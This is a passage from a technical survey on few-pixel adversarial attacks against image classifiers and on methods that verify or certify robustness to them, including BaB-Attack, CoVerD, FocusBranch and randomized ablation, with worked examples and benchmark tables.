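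On a real photograph, the penalty can also have the side effect of smoothing out texture. If a pixel is brighter than all four of its neighbours, darkening it by a small amount *t* adds *t* to the ℓ1 norm and takes 4*t* off the total variation. When λ is above ¼, this change lowers the objective even if it does nothing to fool the network. The optimum would then smooth away isolated bright and dark pixels throughout the textured parts of the image and would no longer be sparse in any useful sense. So λ has to be small, which gives less protection against visible dots.

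Whether a perturbation is invisible has to be tested on people, because no solver can prove it. Total variation, like Croce and Hein's local cap, is a guess about where people overlook changes, and it can be wrong. Sen and colleagues found that people notice changes around a cat's eyes more readily than scattered ones. Eyes usually have strong contrast, so a total variation penalty may well steer changes towards them.

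For provable sparsity, the two-run program of the previous section, which minimises the pixel count before total variation, is the better choice.

### Searching over ReLU states

When every ReLU in a network is fixed on or off, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the best attack among the images that produce those states. *Linear Program Powered Attack* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2021) proposed a linear program as a fast alternative to exact mixed-integer programming, which takes too long, and to popular attacks that do poorly against robust networks. But a network with *N* ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations of states, each with its own linear program.

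Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) search this space directly in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. Their method, BaB-Attack, is for dense ℓ∞ perturbations, but its ideas don't depend on the norm. They say general solvers are slow for three reasons: the solvers apply generic techniques to a problem with known structure, cannot use the results of fast gradient attacks, and run mostly on CPUs instead of GPUs.

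BaB-Attack replaces the solver's linear programs with bound propagation, which computes a valid lower bound on the margin layer by layer and can handle thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. The main search then repeats these steps:

1. Take the cases chosen in the last round and split each on eight more ReLUs, which gives 256 new cases per old one.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin for every new case and discard those with a positive bound, since they contain no adversarial example.
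3. Draw a limited number of the remaining cases at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A case whose bound is lower by 10 is about 2.7 times as likely to come up.
4. Hand the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver, which has far fewer open switches left to deal with.

Beam search keeps only a limited number of cases per round. Verifiers normally open the case with the worst bound first, which gives a wide, shallow tree. That suits a proof, but adversarial examples are at the bottom of the tree, which beam search reaches sooner.

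BaB-Attack runs a second search at the same time, starting from the bottom of the tree. It keeps a pool of near misses, which are images from gradient attacks whose margin is small but still positive. The second search takes one of these images, fixes the ReLUs that have the same state across the pool, and uses a solver to optimise the others. The main search also fixes ReLUs that have the same state across the pool.

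### What BaB-Attack finds

Zhang and colleagues tested only images that a leading verifier had failed to certify and that existing attacks had failed to turn into adversarial examples. Those attacks were two kinds of PGD with 500 random restarts and AutoAttack, a standard set of dense attacks. The table shows how many of these images each method turned into adversarial examples within an hour, with the average time in brackets. The averages exclude images on which the method ran out of time.

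| Network | Undecided images | Gurobi | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST, B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10, C | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10, D | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10, E | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10, F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

Gurobi received tighter bounds on each neuron than Tjeng and colleagues had used, so the comparison is fair to it. BaB-Attack is roughly ten times as fast as Gurobi on most of the networks and never finds fewer adversarial examples. Six other attacks, including a more powerful setting of AutoAttack, did much worse. The best of them, a random search, succeeded on seven images across all six networks, compared with 88 for BaB-Attack.

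But those 88 come from 3,200 undecided images, so more than 97% stayed undecided. On network B, the earlier attacks and the verifier had shown that robust accuracy was between 67.5% and 73.6%. BaB-Attack's 32 new examples lower the upper bound to 73.3%.

Most of the gain comes from the near misses. On network B, beam search found adversarial examples for four images when it chose cases at random and for six when it used the verifier's bounds. Adding the search from the bottom raised the total to 31. A tree search for sparse attacks could presumably also benefit from the near misses of Sparse-RS or σ-zero, although Zhang and colleagues did not try this. It would also have to choose which pixels to change and handle more undecided ReLUs.

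Beam search makes BaB-Attack faster, but it drops cases that might contain an adversarial example and never returns to them. The attack is therefore heuristic, and its failure does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Zhang and colleagues note that a version with backtracking would be complete but would need an infeasible amount of time and memory. Even without backtracking, BaB-Attack can take minutes per image, and they recommend it only for images on which faster attacks have failed.

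### Promising cases first, without dropping the rest

Later work tries to find adversarial examples early and still keep the proof. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which changes only the order in which a verifier visits its cases. Each case that remains open after bounding gets the score

$$w\,\frac{d}{N} + (1-w)\,\frac{b}{b_{\min}},$$

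where *d* is the number of ReLUs already fixed, *N* the number in the network, *b* the case's negative lower bound, *b*ₘᵢₙ the most negative bound, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. A bad bound deep in the tree counts for more, because the relaxation is tighter there and has less room to be wrong.

ABONN combines the score with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly follows the best-scoring branch but adds a bonus for branches it has visited less. In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, the first split gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN follows the −2.65 branch and finds an adversarial example with two fewer bound computations than a search that treats both branches alike. If no adversarial example exists, ABONN eventually rules out every branch and certifies the image.

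On 552 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, again with ℓ∞ perturbations, ABONN's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 15.2× on MNIST and 24.7× on CIFAR-10. Searching the branches in a better order helps mainly when an adversarial example exists, because proving that none exists requires ruling out every branch, whatever the order.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents Oliva, a rival to ABONN, and criticises ABONN for exploring the tree by a fixed policy, which can do badly if the score is a poor guide. One version of Oliva makes random choices, so rerunning it with a different seed explores the tree differently and may succeed after a failed run.

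### Bounds on the pixel count that tighten over time

Unlike these searches, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) works directly with the number of changed pixels, the ℓ0 count, which it calls the Hamming distance. Its search is exhaustive, while the others use branch and bound. It produces lower and upper bounds on the minimum count, and the user can stop it at any time and keep the current bounds.

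The method tests every pixel, then every pair, then every set of three. For each set, it tries a grid of values and records the largest drop in the network's confidence in its original answer. If the set with the largest drop doesn't change the answer, the method raises the lower bound to the size of that set. For the upper bound, it applies the recorded changes one after another, largest drop first, until the answer changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

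Ruan and colleagues used a grid step of 0.25, which gives four values per pixel. The number of images to classify then grows as follows.

| Image | Single pixels | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14, grey | 784 | 305,760 | 79 million |
| 28 × 28, grey | 3,136 | 4.9 million | 5.1 billion |

They tested sets of up to three pixels on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and up to pairs on full-size digits. On the hardest small digit they show, the single-pixel round gave an upper bound of 27 pixels, and testing pairs cut the gap between the bounds from 26 pixels to 1. Across 5,300 small digits, the single-pixel round took under a tenth of a second per image. The midpoint of the bounds averaged 1.97 pixels after that round and 2.1 at the end.

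The upper bounds are also competitive as attacks. On CIFAR-10, the first round alone needed an average of 2.62 changes per image, fewer than any of the five attacks in the comparison. Ruan and colleagues describe these as pixel changes, although their formal definition counts changed entries. On MNIST, the method was 18 times as fast as the saliency-map attack and 100 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's attack.

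The lower bounds, however, are much weaker than the title suggests, for two reasons.

A grid search can miss an adversarial value, as can a search limited to extreme colours. If the margin depends on one grey pixel *v* as 10|*v* − 0.375| − 0.5, every value between 0.325 and 0.425 causes a misclassification, but the margin is 0.75 at the grid points 0.25 and 0.5. Ruan and colleagues prove that the grid's error for one pixel is at most *L*/8 at their step size, where *L* is a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, this guarantee gives no information once *L* reaches 8. A valid lower bound would have to subtract this error.

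Using a finer grid does not fix the other problem. With more than two classes, the change that most lowers confidence in the original class may not be the one that changes the predicted class. Suppose the network gives three classes confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing one pixel gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and changing another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first change causes the larger drop but leaves the predicted class the same, so the method raises its lower bound to one pixel, even though the second change produces an adversarial example. Checking the predicted class at every grid point would fix this with almost no extra computation, since the network has already classified those images.

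For one ImageNet photograph, Ruan and colleagues give a robustness of 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16, a deeper network. They tested only single pixels, which cannot establish a lower bound anywhere near 15. The VGG-16 figure is therefore the midpoint of a wide range and mostly reflects how many changes the attack happened to need.

A sound lower bound has to cover every value the chosen pixels can take. Deng and colleagues achieve this with a tree that branches on pixel locations and uses bound propagation instead of a grid.

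## Proving that no few-pixel attack exists

Most neural-network verifiers work with a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image inside it. For dense changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, the box is small. A sparse attacker can choose any pixel and give it any value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box that contains all the allowed images runs from 0 to 1 in every pixel, even if the attacker can change only one pixel. The proof then always fails, because that box contains every possible image and no useful classifier gives them all the same answer.

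A box becomes manageable if only some pixels may vary from their original values. Checking a separate box for every set of five pixels would prove robustness to five-pixel changes, but an MNIST digit has 2.4 trillion such sets. If a single check succeeds on a box with 50 free pixels, it rules out attacks on all 2.1 million sets of five pixels among those 50.

### Blocks that cover every set of *k* pixels

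A covering design is a collection of pixel blocks of equal size, chosen so that every set of *k* pixels lies inside at least one block. No attack on *k* pixels exists if, for every block, the network's predicted class stays the same for all allowed values of that block's pixels while the other pixels are fixed.

For an image of seven pixels and a budget of two, these seven blocks are enough:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

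Each of the 21 pairs of pixels appears in exactly one block, so seven checks replace 21. Mathematicians call this arrangement the Fano plane.

Using larger blocks reduces the number needed much further. The table gives the smallest number of blocks that could cover every set of five pixels in an MNIST digit if no two blocks shared such a set. Real designs need more blocks because some sets fall in more than one block.

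| Pixels per block | Sets of five pixels in one block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 9.7 billion |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,369 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 962 |

But a box with more free pixels also contains more images, so it is harder to verify. If 200 pixels are free, the box may contain an adversarial image that changes 40 of them. The check would then fail even if no five-pixel attack exists.

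### Verify, split and solve

Calzone handles this trade-off by starting with large blocks and splitting those that fail. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented it at the programming-languages conference SPLASH (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Cover the image with large blocks and check each one with GPUPoly, a fast bound-propagation program for boxes that runs on graphics processors.
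2. If a block fails, cover it with smaller blocks that still contain every set of *k* of its pixels, and check those.
3. If a block of exactly *k* pixels fails, hand it to a MILP solver, which either proves that block safe or returns an adversarial example.

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.1 on the seven-pixel image, and changing pixels 1 to 7 can lower the margin by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Together the pixels can lower it by 2.0, so the box with all seven free fails. Of the seven blocks above, {1, 2, 3} fails because its pixels can lower the margin by 1.2, and the other six pass because theirs can lower it by at most 1.0. Calzone would then split {1, 2, 3} into its three pairs, which can lower the margin by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All three pass, so the seven block checks and three pair checks prove that no two-pixel attack exists.

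The bounds are exact for a linear classifier, so this example never reaches the solver. For a network, GPUPoly's relaxation can fail to verify a block of *k* pixels that is safe. Only the slower, exact solver can decide such cases, and including it makes the procedure complete.

The sizes of the blocks largely determine the running time. Calzone first tests random blocks of each size to estimate how often they pass and how long a check takes. It then uses dynamic programming to choose, for each size, how finely to split a block that fails. In simplified form, the expected time for a block of *b* pixels is

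$$T(b) = c_b + (1-p_b)\,\min_{k \le b' < b} N(b,b')\,T(b'),$$

where *c*_b is the time for one check, *p*_b is the share of blocks of that size that pass, and *N*(*b*, *b*′) is the number of blocks of *b*′ pixels in the covering of a block of *b*. The calculation begins at *b* = *k*, where a failed check costs one run of the solver, and works upwards.

### Blocks of unequal size

In 2024, Shapira and colleagues followed Calzone with CoVerD, which uses better coverings for the first step. Some of the coverings with the fewest blocks come from finite geometry, as the Fano plane does, but they exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the number of pixels in an image. So CoVerD starts from a covering with more points than the image has pixels, assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points, and deletes the unused points from every block.

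Deleting point 7 from the Fano plane, for example, gives a covering for an image of six pixels. Four blocks keep all three of their pixels, and the other three shrink to the pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}. Every pair of pixels is still in some block, but the blocks differ in size. Shapira and colleagues call the result a covering verification design.

Building every large covering that could serve as a starting point would take too much time and memory, so CoVerD predicts the spread of block sizes from formulas for its mean and variance. In the six-pixel example, the mean is 3 × 6/7, or about 2.57. CoVerD combines this prediction with the measured success rates and times, picks the covering with the shortest expected verification time, and generates its blocks as needed. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four-pixel budgets and 5.1 times as fast for five-pixel budgets.

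Even so, verifying one image can take about a million calls to GPUPoly. Each call also covers changes to more pixels than the attacker can alter, because every pixel in the block may change at once.

### The convex hull of a pixel budget

Bound propagation relies on convex sets, but the set of images with at most *k* changed pixels is not convex. The smallest convex set that contains it is its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of allowed images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, worked out exactly what this hull is.

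Let pixel *i* have the original value *x*ᵢ and limits *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. For any new value *y*ᵢ, let *r*ᵢ be the fraction of the available distance that the pixel has moved:

$$r_i(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y_i - x_i}{b_i - x_i} & \text{if } y_i > x_i,\\[2mm] \dfrac{x_i - y_i}{x_i - a_i} & \text{if } y_i < x_i,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y_i = x_i. \end{cases}$$

The theorem states that the convex hull is the set of images for which

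$$a_i \le y_i \le b_i \ \text{ for every pixel} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i r_i(y) \le k.$$

The left-hand condition describes the box. The condition on the sum describes a polytope, a flat-sided shape that resembles an ℓ1 ball stretched by a different amount in each direction. For an entirely black image, *r*ᵢ equals the change in the pixel, so the sum is the ordinary ℓ1 norm. For a mid-grey pixel, a change of 0.5 counts as a full unit.

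The hull lies inside the intersection because every image with at most *k* changed pixels satisfies both conditions, and both describe convex sets. To prove that the intersection also lies inside the hull, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen look at its corners, the points that are not midpoints of two other points in it. Suppose a point in the intersection has a pixel that has moved only part of the way to its limit. If the sum is below *k*, that pixel can move slightly further or slightly back without leaving the intersection, so the point is a midpoint and not a corner. If the sum is exactly *k*, a whole number, at least one other pixel must also have moved only part of the way. Moving either pixel slightly forward and the other back by the same fraction keeps the sum at *k*, so the point is again a midpoint. At a corner, each pixel therefore has its original value or sits at a limit, and at most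 *k* pixels have moved. Every corner is thus an allowed image, and every point in the intersection is an average of corners.

For colour images, *r*ᵢ is the largest fraction among the pixel's three channels, which gives the hull for the pixel-wise count. The theorem also holds for any limits on the pixels, so it covers greyscale images with amplitude caps, including Croce and Hein's local cap.

### Adding up only the *k* largest contributions

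Bound propagation bounds a neuron's value by first finding two linear functions of the pixels, one that never exceeds the value and one that never falls below it. It then minimises the lower function and maximises the upper one over all allowed images, which is the only step where the shape of the allowed set matters.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so it is enough to find the minimum over images with at most *k* changed pixels. This is easily done by computing the largest decrease that each pixel can cause and adding up the *k* largest, as the attacker did earlier for a linear classifier. Earlier versions of this rule, including the one in the auto_LiRPA library, assumed single-channel images with values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to other ranges and to colour images.

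In their example, an image has three pixels with values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, each of which may range from −1 to 1. The budget is two, and the neuron computes

$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3.$$

Its value for the original image is 3.95. Pixel 1 can lower it by 1.4, pixel 2 by 3 and pixel 3 by 11.55.

| Allowed region | Amount subtracted from 3.95 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| At most two changed pixels, or their convex hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
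| Polytope without the box | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The polytope alone gives the worst bound because it lets pixel 3 use the whole budget. That pixel could then fall to −2.65, twice as far as its limit of −1 allows. The goal in the example is to prove that the network's output is never negative. The box gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove this, but the rule for two changed pixels gives 0.05, which is enough.

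The polytope does poorly even though it has almost the same volume as the hull. By Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's formulas, with 20 pixels and a budget of two, the polytope is only about 0.002% larger than the hull, while the box is about two trillion times larger. But a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and the polytope's long, thin corners stick out of the box but contain hardly any volume. In tests on random blocks with budgets above four, even the box gave more successful proofs than the polytope.

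The rule helps most when the verifier applies it at every neuron. The three-pixel network from the section on mixed-integer programming has margin 0.5 − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 0.3*x*₃. For a budget of one, applying the rule at every neuron gives the same bound of 0.2 as in that section. If the verifier used the box for the ReLU's input and the rule only for the final margin, it would get a bound of 0, which can't rule out an attack.

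### The rule alone and inside CoVerD

The rule is usually too loose to prove anything by itself on networks of realistic size. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it with a one-pixel budget on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. Calzone had already established which images were robust.

| Data | Network | Robust images | Proved by the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, 6 × 200 | 97 | 94 |
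| MNIST | ConvSmall | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmallPGD | 61 | 0 |

The rule finds the exact minimum of each linear function, so the looseness comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear functions. An attacker who can choose any pixel can affect many different ReLUs, and the verifier has to find one set of linear functions that is valid for all these choices.

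The rule works well inside CoVerD because restricting the choice to a block of pixels makes the relaxation tighter. The verifier now lets at most *k* pixels in a block change, rather than all of them. In the seven-pixel example, the block {1, 2, 3} failed because its three pixels could together lower the margin by 1.2. Any two of them can lower it by at most 0.9, so the block now passes without a split. CoVerD can therefore use larger blocks and needs fewer of them.

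The rule made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For a fully connected MNIST network and a budget of four, the time for the first test image fell from 24 minutes to under 4. For the ConvSmall network and a budget of five, CoVerD without the rule did not finish three of the first ten images within five hours. With the rule, it finished each of them in 72 to 148 minutes. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes. These times are for eight A100 graphics processors working on one image at a time, so few-pixel certificates still require a lot of computation.

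### Confining only some of the changed pixels

CoVerD has to find a block that contains all *k* changed pixels. FocusBranch, a later verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also handle cases in which only some of the changed pixels lie in a known set. Each case is a node in its search tree, defined by a focus set *S* of pixels and a level *l*, a whole number from 0 to *k*. The node allows any change to at most *k* pixels, of which at most *k* − *l* lie outside *S*. If the attacker changes exactly *k* pixels, at least *l* of them must therefore be in *S*.

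For an image of eight pixels with a budget of *k* = 4, focus set *S* = {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2, the node includes changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them are outside *S*. It excludes changes to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of them are outside. Level 0 has no restriction, so one node covers the whole problem. At level *k*, every changed pixel must be in *S*, so the node is one of CoVerD's blocks.

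If FocusBranch can't prove a node safe, it splits the node in one of two ways:

- **The focus set has more than *l* pixels.** FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets that contain every group of *l* of its pixels, and keeps the level the same. In the example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs from {1, 3, 7, 8}.
- **The focus set has exactly *l* pixels.** FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The set {1, 3} at level 2 produces six new sets at level 3, one for each remaining pixel.

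A node with exactly *k* pixels at level *k* cannot be split further. If its bound fails, it goes to Gurobi.

Proofs at low levels can save a lot of work. Suppose the budget is five pixels and FocusBranch proves that an MNIST digit is safe whenever pixels 1 and 3 are both open to change, whatever the other three pixels are. That result covers 79 million sets of five pixels. If FocusBranch proved the same for every pair, about 300,000 bounds would cover all 2.4 trillion sets.

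### Bounding a node

The bound is a small extension of the rule for the *k* largest contributions. FocusBranch takes the *l* largest contributions from inside the focus set, then the *k* − *l* largest from all the pixels that remain. Suppose the eight pixels in the example can lower a linear function by these amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
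| Largest decrease | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

With no restriction, the four largest are those of pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 3.0. With the focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} at level 2, pixels 1 and 7 come first, then pixels 2 and 4, for a total of 2.2. FocusBranch applies this rule to every neuron as well as to the margin, so splitting a node also tightens the relaxation of its ReLUs.

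The three-pixel network shows a complete run with a budget of two:

| Focus set | Level | Lower bound on margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.5 | split |
| {1} | 1 | −0.5 | split |
| {2} | 1 | −0.5 | split |
| {3} | 1 | 0.2 | safe |
| {1, 2} | 2 | −0.5 | send to the solver |

With the focus set {3} at level 1, only one of pixels 1 and 2 can change, so the ReLU stays off. This proves no successful two-pixel attack includes pixel 3. FocusBranch can therefore drop {1, 3} and {2, 3} without bounding them. Only {1, 2} is left for the solver, which returns the attack that turns both pixels white. On larger images, FocusBranch also drops a set if removing one of its pixels gives a set it has already proved safe.

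### Choosing where to start

Starting at a low level means fewer nodes but looser bounds. FocusBranch chooses the starting level separately for each image. It samples nodes of many sizes at every level, measures how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, and estimates the total time for each starting level. For each level, it also plans how to split large focus sets, using the same kind of dynamic programming as Calzone.

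The best starting level depends strongly on the type of network. For a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 367 images on fully connected networks and started below level 5 on 290 of them. On convolutional networks it verified 274 and started below level 5 on only one. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. The linear bounds then depend on only a few pixels, so an attacker with even one unrestricted pixel can pick one of those and do much of the damage that changing the whole image would do. Confining all the changed pixels to a block avoids this, because most blocks contain few of the pixels that affect any one neuron.

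Both ways of splitting help FocusBranch verify more images. On one fully connected MNIST network, with a budget of five pixels, it verified 61 of 70 images using both, 49 when it only added pixels one at a time, and 56 when it only split blocks.

### How many images FocusBranch verifies

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly on 100 images each. They left out images that the network misclassified or that already had a known adversarial example within the budget. FocusBranch ran on four H100 graphics processors for up to 30 minutes per image, or up to an hour on the largest network.

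| Pixel budget | Images to verify | Verified | Share | Verified with the solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% | 57 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% | 85 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% | 54 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% | 10 |

Bound propagation alone was enough for more than nine in ten of the verified images. The low number of solver calls at a budget of six is probably due to the time limit, since verification of an image with many undecided nodes would time out before the solver could settle them.

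At a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verifies 641 images, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the rule for the *k* largest contributions and 100 for the original CoVerD.

| Networks | Images to verify | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the rule | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |

The time limit accounts for part of the difference. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed five hours per image and used twice as many graphics processors, so a 30-minute limit is a severe test for CoVerD. The choice of networks matters too. Deng and colleagues trained five of the six fully connected networks to resist sparse changes, which makes them easier to verify. These five account for 150 of the 266 additional images that FocusBranch verified over its closest rival. But FocusBranch also verified more images on the remaining fully connected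 network, which came from CoVerD's own benchmarks, by 47 to 9.

### Mixed-integer programming alone

Deng and colleagues also gave the whole problem to Gurobi, using Tjeng and colleagues' formulation with an added pixel budget. On convolutional networks, Gurobi verified no cases at budgets from three to six pixels, while FocusBranch verified 1,200, counting each image separately at each budget. The convolutional networks in these tests have thousands of ReLUs, and a sparse attacker can change the state of many of them.

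On the small fully connected networks, Gurobi, a general solver, did surprisingly well on its own. Over the four budgets it verified 1,245 cases, compared with 1,235 for CoVerD, a specialised verifier, using the rule for the *k* largest contributions, and 1,599 for FocusBranch. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe Calzone, CoVerD's predecessor, as faster than an approach based on MILP, but most of the networks they tested were convolutional.

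Gurobi is also the better choice for the few cases that FocusBranch can't settle with bounds. When Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, FocusBranch ran ten times slower on average on their smallest network.

### How much comes from batching

FocusBranch bounds hundreds or thousands of nodes at once on each graphics processor, whereas CoVerD checks its blocks one at a time on each processor. To separate the effect of parallel processing from that of the search method, Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on a single processor with no parallel work for either tool. FocusBranch's total fell from 1,020 cases to 432, and CoVerD with the rule for the *k* largest contributions verified 352.

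| Networks | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the rule | Speed-up on cases both verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5× |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1× |

On fully connected networks, most of FocusBranch's advantage comes from its search, because it can start at low levels. On convolutional networks, it nearly always starts at level *k*, where it does almost the same work as CoVerD. The speed-up there was 11.5× with parallel work and almost disappeared without it, so batching explains nearly all of it.

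Small differences in these counts mean little. On one network, FocusBranch verified 15 images and CoVerD 18, but a repeat with the same settings gave 18 for FocusBranch and 12 for CoVerD. Deng and colleagues attribute this to small variations in measured running times, which can lead the planners to choose different block sizes. They have since smoothed FocusBranch's estimates, and in their tests it now chooses the same plan every time.

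### How far these proofs reach

The networks in these tests are small, and most have between a few hundred and about 5,000 neurons. Verifying the largest, an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, was feasible only at a budget of three pixels, where FocusBranch verified eight of nine images in an average of 13 minutes each. CoVerD's unequal blocks are available only for budgets of three to six pixels, and at six FocusBranch fails on more than 40% of the images.

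Colour makes the problem harder, because changing three pixels can alter nine values. Deng and colleagues tested one network with 4,852 neurons on ten CIFAR-10 images, allowing three pixels to change. The network classified nine images correctly. Adversarial examples were already available for four of these, and FocusBranch verified four of the other five. Because the bounds were loose, FocusBranch relied heavily on the solver. By comparison, tests of sparse attacks commonly allow changes to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 or more on ImageNet.

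FocusBranch is also slow to find adversarial examples, since it processes all the nodes at one level before going deeper and usually finds an attack only when it examines a complete set of *k* pixels. Deng and colleagues therefore ran σ-zero on the greyscale images first. They expect tighter relaxations to extend FocusBranch to larger networks. For photographs of ImageNet size, current few-pixel certificates come from a different kind of classifier, which votes over many partial copies of the image.

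## Certificates from classifiers that vote over partial images

An alternative to verifying an already trained network is to build a classifier whose design makes its robustness easy to prove. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make many copies of an image, each showing a few randomly chosen pixels and hiding the rest. A network called the base classifier labels every copy, and the class with the most votes wins. Changing a few pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them, so an attacker cannot overturn a large enough majority. The method, randomised ablation, adapts randomised smoothing, which takes a similar vote over copies with random noise added and mostly gives ℓ1 and ℓ2 guarantees.

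### How many votes a few pixels can change

A six-pixel image has 15 partial copies that show two pixels each, and each pixel appears in five of them. The classifier casts one vote per copy. If the correct class wins 13 to 2, an attacker who changes one pixel can at worst move five votes to the rival class. The result is then 8 to 7, and the answer stays the same. If the vote were 12 to 3, the same attack could make it 7 to 8 and change the answer.

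In general, let the image have *d* pixels, let each copy show *e* of them, and let the attacker change *k*. Of the C(*d*, *e*) possible copies, C(*d* − *k*, *e*) show none of the changed pixels. The share that shows at least one is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-k}{e}}{\binom{d}{e}}.$$

All other copies are identical before and after the attack, so no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. The correct class is sure to win if its share exceeds ½ + Δ or if its lead over every rival exceeds 2Δ. The second condition is enough because at worst the correct class loses Δ and one rival gains Δ. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

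For an MNIST digit with *d* = 784, *e* = 45 and *k* = 8,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{776}{45}}{\binom{784}{45}} \approx 0.378.$$

Eight pixels are 1% of the image, but at least one of them appears in 38% of the copies. To certify a prediction against changes to any eight pixels, the correct class needs more than 87.8% of the vote, or a lead of more than 75.6 percentage points. The required share rises to 91.4% for nine pixels and 98.0% for eleven. For twelve it exceeds 100%, so when each copy shows 45 pixels, even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against changes to more than eleven.

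### Estimating the vote

An MNIST digit has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible partial copies that keep 45 pixels, too many to classify. Levine and Feizi classify 1,000 random copies to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. From the second sample they compute a lower limit on the true share, with at most a 5% chance that the limit is too high. A certificate for changes to eight pixels requires a limit above 87.8%, so the leading class needs about 88.4% of the 10,000 votes.

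These certificates are weaker than a verifier's proof because each has up to a 5% chance of resting on a wrong estimate. Using more copies can make this risk much smaller. Levine and Feizi's median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet didn't change when they used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible copies, but the classifier in use has to estimate that vote from a fresh sample each time. If the two leading classes are too close to separate, it abstains, which happened on 0.45% of MNIST digits.

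The base classifier must distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi's ablation method therefore represents a grey pixel of value *s* by the pair (*s*, 1 − *s*) and a hidden pixel by (0, 0), which matches no shade of grey. Another method from the same year replaces the hidden pixels with random values, so the network cannot distinguish them from the original ones. Its median certificate on MNIST was four pixels, half that of ablation. Ablation does better on images because the base classifier labels more of the copies correctly. But *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies both methods to text, proves that for the same share of the vote, random replacement certifies at least as many changes as ablation.

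### How many pixels to show

Showing more pixels in each copy makes the copies easier to classify, but each changed pixel then appears in more of them. The table gives results for MNIST. The median certificate is the largest budget at which at least half of all test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Pixels shown | Accuracy | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
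| 15 | 86.1% | 0 |
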